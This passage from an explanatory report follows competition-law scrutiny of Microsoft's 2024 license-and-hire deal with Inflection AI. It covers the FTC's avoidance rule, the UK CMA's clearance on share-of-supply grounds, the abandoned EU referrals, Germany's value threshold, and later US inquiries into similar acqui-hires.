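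Microsoft said it took its reporting duties seriously and was "confident that we have complied with those obligations", in a statement quoted in GeekWire's *Reports Microsoft under new antitrust scrutiny over Inflection deal and AI dominance*. The statement did not give the legal reasoning, but the obvious defense is the FTC's own position on non-exclusive licenses.

The FTC can overcome that defense if it proves that the companies deliberately avoided a filing. Rule 801.90 requires the agencies to disregard any transaction or device that companies use to avoid a filing, and to apply the Act to the substance of the deal. Under this rule, the FTC could have treated the license fee as the price of an acquisition. Kiplinger noted that the FTC could then have sought a fine, or suspended the deal during a full investigation.

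After a case about Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical business, FTC staff explained how they interpret the rule. Toshiba needed to book the proceeds before its financial year ended in March 2016, which left too little time for a normal review. Canon paid $6.1 billion that month for a nonvoting share and options, then used the options to take control in December, after it had filed and received clearance. In 2019 each company agreed to pay a $2.5 million penalty. The staff accepted that Toshiba might have had a legitimate reason to hurry, but said the benefit it sought came directly from delaying the filing. They said a structure chosen for a benefit unrelated to the delay, such as a lower tax bill, would not have broken the rule.

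By that test, the public evidence on Inflection is mixed. Microsoft said it wanted protection from lawsuits and had no use for a second chatbot. Neither reason depends on avoiding a filing, but a desire for speed would. The letter of intent is dated 1 March and Microsoft announced the deal 18 days later, so the usual waiting period would not have ended even if the companies had filed on the first day. The structure therefore saved them time, but the dates don't show that they chose it for that reason.

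The law firm HSF Kramer argues that license-and-hire deals should not normally count as avoidance. In past cases, buyers used banks or partnerships to hold shares for them, paid almost everything before filing, or rearranged ownership after clearance. The firm finds none of these features in a typical license-and-hire deal, which leaves the startup in business and free to license its technology to others. It concedes that a license could be exclusive in practice, for instance if the startup dissolved after granting it. Inflection stayed in business and offered its models to other customers, which helps Microsoft on this point.

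The agencies can investigate a completed deal and challenge it on competition grounds even if the companies did not have to report it. But completed deals are difficult to undo, and paying the license fee out to Inflection's investors would make it harder, because reversing the deal could have meant recovering money from shareholders or leaving Microsoft without a refund.

### Britain's test for a merger

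The British inquiry became public on 24 April 2024, when the CMA invited comments. The CMA opened a formal investigation on 16 July and cleared the deal on 4 September, according to its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). It had extended its deadline to make up for about five weeks in May and June because of failures to comply with its formal demands for information.

British merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control. An enterprise is the activities of a business, or part of them, so one company can acquire an enterprise without buying another company's shares. The deal must also pass one of two size tests, neither of which depends on its price. The first is based on the target's turnover in Britain. The second, the share of supply test, requires the two businesses together to supply at least 25% of some kind of goods or services, with both contributing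 to the total.

Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", meaning resources any company could gather by recruiting staff and buying equipment. The distinction comes from a 2015 Supreme Court judgment about SeaFrance, a failed ferry operator. It is meant to let companies grow by hiring and buying without each step counting as a merger.

Microsoft pointed out that each employee had resigned and accepted an individual offer, and that Inflection still controlled the future of Pi and its intellectual property. It also described Inflection as a single "AI studio" that used its free chatbot to demonstrate technology it would sell to businesses, and said this combined business had not continued inside Microsoft. In late August, Inflection announced limits on free use of Pi while it built up its business products. Microsoft sent this news to the CMA as further evidence that Pi's future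 depended on Inflection.

In response, the CMA asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by acquiring the same resources separately, and whether the extra benefit came from those resources having been used together at Inflection. It concluded that both were true. Microsoft had obtained a team with shared know-how, established projects and common ways of working, which could start work on Microsoft's products immediately. Although the employees had resigned separately, the core of the team had still moved to Microsoft.

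The CMA considered the team and its know-how enough to make up an enterprise. The license strengthened this conclusion but was not necessary for it. By that logic, Microsoft would have acquired an enterprise even if it had paid Inflection nothing. Microsoft's argument that the license only protected against litigation did not change the conclusion, because the CMA looked at what Microsoft ended up with, which was almost all the staff, their know-how and the right to use Inflection's technology.

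Of the two payments, the one for the waiver featured more prominently in the CMA's reasoning. The waiver had to be in place before Microsoft made its job offers, and the CMA described it when explaining why the order of events did not undermine its finding. In the published text, the CMA did not use the waiver's price as evidence.

### Why Britain had jurisdiction but cleared the deal

Inflection failed the turnover test, so the CMA relied on share of supply. It used visits to chatbot websites from Britain in February 2024.

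| Chatbot | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60–70% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0–5% |
| Pi | 0–5% |
| All three | 60–70% |

The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because it considered that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI's policy through its 2019 investment. Jurisdiction depended on this step because Copilot and Pi together had at most 10% of visits, far short of the 25% that the test requires.

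Microsoft objected that the figures left out mobile apps and chatbots built into other software. It also argued that it had gained no share of supply, because it had not acquired Pi or its users. The CMA acknowledged the gaps in the data but found that website visits were a reasonable proxy for the chatbots' relative strength.

Pi's small share brought the deal within the CMA's jurisdiction and was also one reason the CMA cleared it. Pi's share of visits stayed broadly flat in early 2024 while many rivals' traffic grew. Competitors told the CMA that they did not regard Pi's emotional intelligence as a serious competitive constraint. The CMA thought these competitors could readily copy many of the features Inflection was developing, and expected Inflection to find it very hard to win customers from them. It found no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition in consumer chatbots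 or the underlying AI models, and did not refer the deal for an in-depth investigation.

The reported $650 million was a lot to pay in connection with such a weak competitor. In its published reasoning, the CMA did not infer that Microsoft was paying to remove a future rival, which competition authorities sometimes worry about when a large company pays a high price. The price does not imply that Pi was a threat to Copilot either, since Microsoft also needed the investors' cooperation to hire the team.

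The CMA also spoke to some of Inflection's investors, but it did not name them or publish what they said about the payout. Its passage on investors draws partly on a call on 21 June 2024 with someone whose identity it withheld, and is so heavily redacted that it reveals almost nothing about what they received. According to the legible parts, Inflection had considered concentrating on business customers before it decided the deal was "the right thing to do".

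### The European referral requests

Seven EU member states asked the European Commission to review the deal under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets national authorities refer some smaller deals to the Commission. The deal needed a referral because the EU's own thresholds depend on the companies' turnover, and Inflection had very little. As in Britain, a high price could not make up for low turnover.

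On 3 September 2024, the day before the British clearance, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not accept referrals from countries that had no power to review a deal under their own merger law. The case concerned the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests. The seven states withdrew their referral requests, and on 18 September the Commission announced that it would not take a decision. It still classed the agreements between Microsoft and Inflection as a "concentration", the EU's legal term for a merger, but made no finding on whether they harmed competition or how Inflection used the money.

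The Commission has since looked for other ways to review such deals. According to WilmerHale, the outgoing head of its competition department reportedly said in August 2025 that the department was encouraging member states to refer license-and-hire deals that fell below the EU thresholds. Some countries have "call-in" powers, which let them require a review of deals below their usual thresholds. Italy used one to refer Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai, and Nvidia challenged the Commission's right to accept the case. A court heard the challenge in March 2026, and lawyers expected a judgment later in the year, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). If the Commission wins, it could review deals like Inflection's when countries with these powers refer them, even if the startup has almost no revenue.

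The Commission also published draft merger guidelines in April 2026 that would treat many purchases of startups as harmless in principle. Goodwin reports that this exemption would not cover "gatekeepers", the large platforms that the EU regulates under its Digital Markets Act. Microsoft is a gatekeeper, so it could not rely on the exemption for a similar deal.

### Germany's value threshold

After the Commission withdrew, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had to decide whether to review the deal. Under German law, a deal can be reviewable when the consideration exceeds €400 million, even if the target has little revenue, as long as the target has substantial operations in Germany. Germany introduced this threshold because buyers sometimes pay large sums for young technology companies with few sales.

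The Bundeskartellamt examined Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and with Inflection's shareholders, according to its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (29 November 2024). It concluded that the transfer of the workforce and the terms for using Inflection's main intellectual property together amounted to a de facto takeover. The consideration exceeded €400 million, but Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few users in Germany for the company's operations there to count as substantial. The authority therefore ended its proceedings without assessing the effect on competition.

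The German statement is the only known official indication of the deal's size. At March 2024 exchange rates, €400 million was about $435 million, and the reported $650 million was about €600 million. The finding supports the press reports but does not confirm their exact figure. The Bundeskartellamt did not publish its own total or list what it had counted, and it may have included items that the press left out, such as the line of credit.

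The reported license fee was worth about €570 million, enough to pass the threshold without the waiver. The test is based on what the buyer gives, so the authority did not need to trace the money further or consider the investors' return multiples. The result would have been the same if Inflection had kept the entire fee.

The contracts with shareholders were probably the waivers, because no known report describes any other agreement between Microsoft and Inflection's investors over the deal. The Bundeskartellamt did not describe the contracts' terms, but it examined the contracts as well as the license and the job offers when it assessed whether Microsoft had in substance taken over the company.

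The outcome depended on where Pi's users lived. A startup that sold for the same price but had many users in Germany could have faced a full review. Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, said the value threshold allowed the authority to examine such hiring deals and prohibit them if necessary.

### American scrutiny since 2024

No outcome of the FTC's Inflection inquiry is publicly known. In a February 2026 letter to the FTC and the Justice Department, three Democratic senators cited the inquiry and the reported $650 million as part of what they called a growing pattern of disguised acquisitions (Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, 2026). They quoted Rule 801.90 and urged the agencies to block or reverse any such deals that broke the law. They also listed inquiries into Amazon's deal with the startup Adept and Google's deal with Character.AI.

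Meanwhile, the FTC was conducting a wider investigation of Microsoft's cloud software and AI products, including Copilot, which Inflection's former staff had joined Microsoft to work on. The agency had recently sent questions to at least half a dozen companies about Microsoft's licensing and other practices, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). It is not known whether that investigation absorbed the Inflection inquiry.

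In January 2026, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was "beginning to examine" hiring deals to make sure they were not an attempt to avoid merger review (Bloomberg, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026). He attributed their popularity partly to the previous administration's hostility to ordinary acquisitions (Goodwin). In March, the FTC's top antitrust official went further, saying such deals appeared designed solely to avoid the reporting rules (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026).

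That month the two agencies asked the public whether the filing rules should change. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) described their concern about deals that leave a startup in existence but no longer able to compete. They were considering new rules for hiring deals and for some non-exclusive licenses. The request did not mention Inflection, but Inflection's deal included both hiring and a non-exclusive license. If the agencies began to treat such licenses as assets, the price would count toward the filing threshold, which a $620 million fee would far exceed.

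Goodwin found that, as of July 2026, the agencies had taken no enforcement action over any license-and-hire deal. The firm suggested that the agencies might consider such deals difficult to challenge under the existing rules without evidence of deliberate avoidance. This is a plausible explanation for the silence on Inflection, though the FTC has not given a reason.

Nvidia's deal with the chip startup Groq may provide the first real test of Microsoft's main defense, that a non-exclusive license needs no filing however much the buyer pays for it. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive license to Groq's technology and hired its founder and other executives. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia chose that structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny, and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup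 Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Reuters puts the deal at $17 billion, while Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq* gives $20 billion. According to Techzine, the department may seek civil penalties if it concludes that Nvidia should have filed. A successful case would weaken Microsoft's defense.
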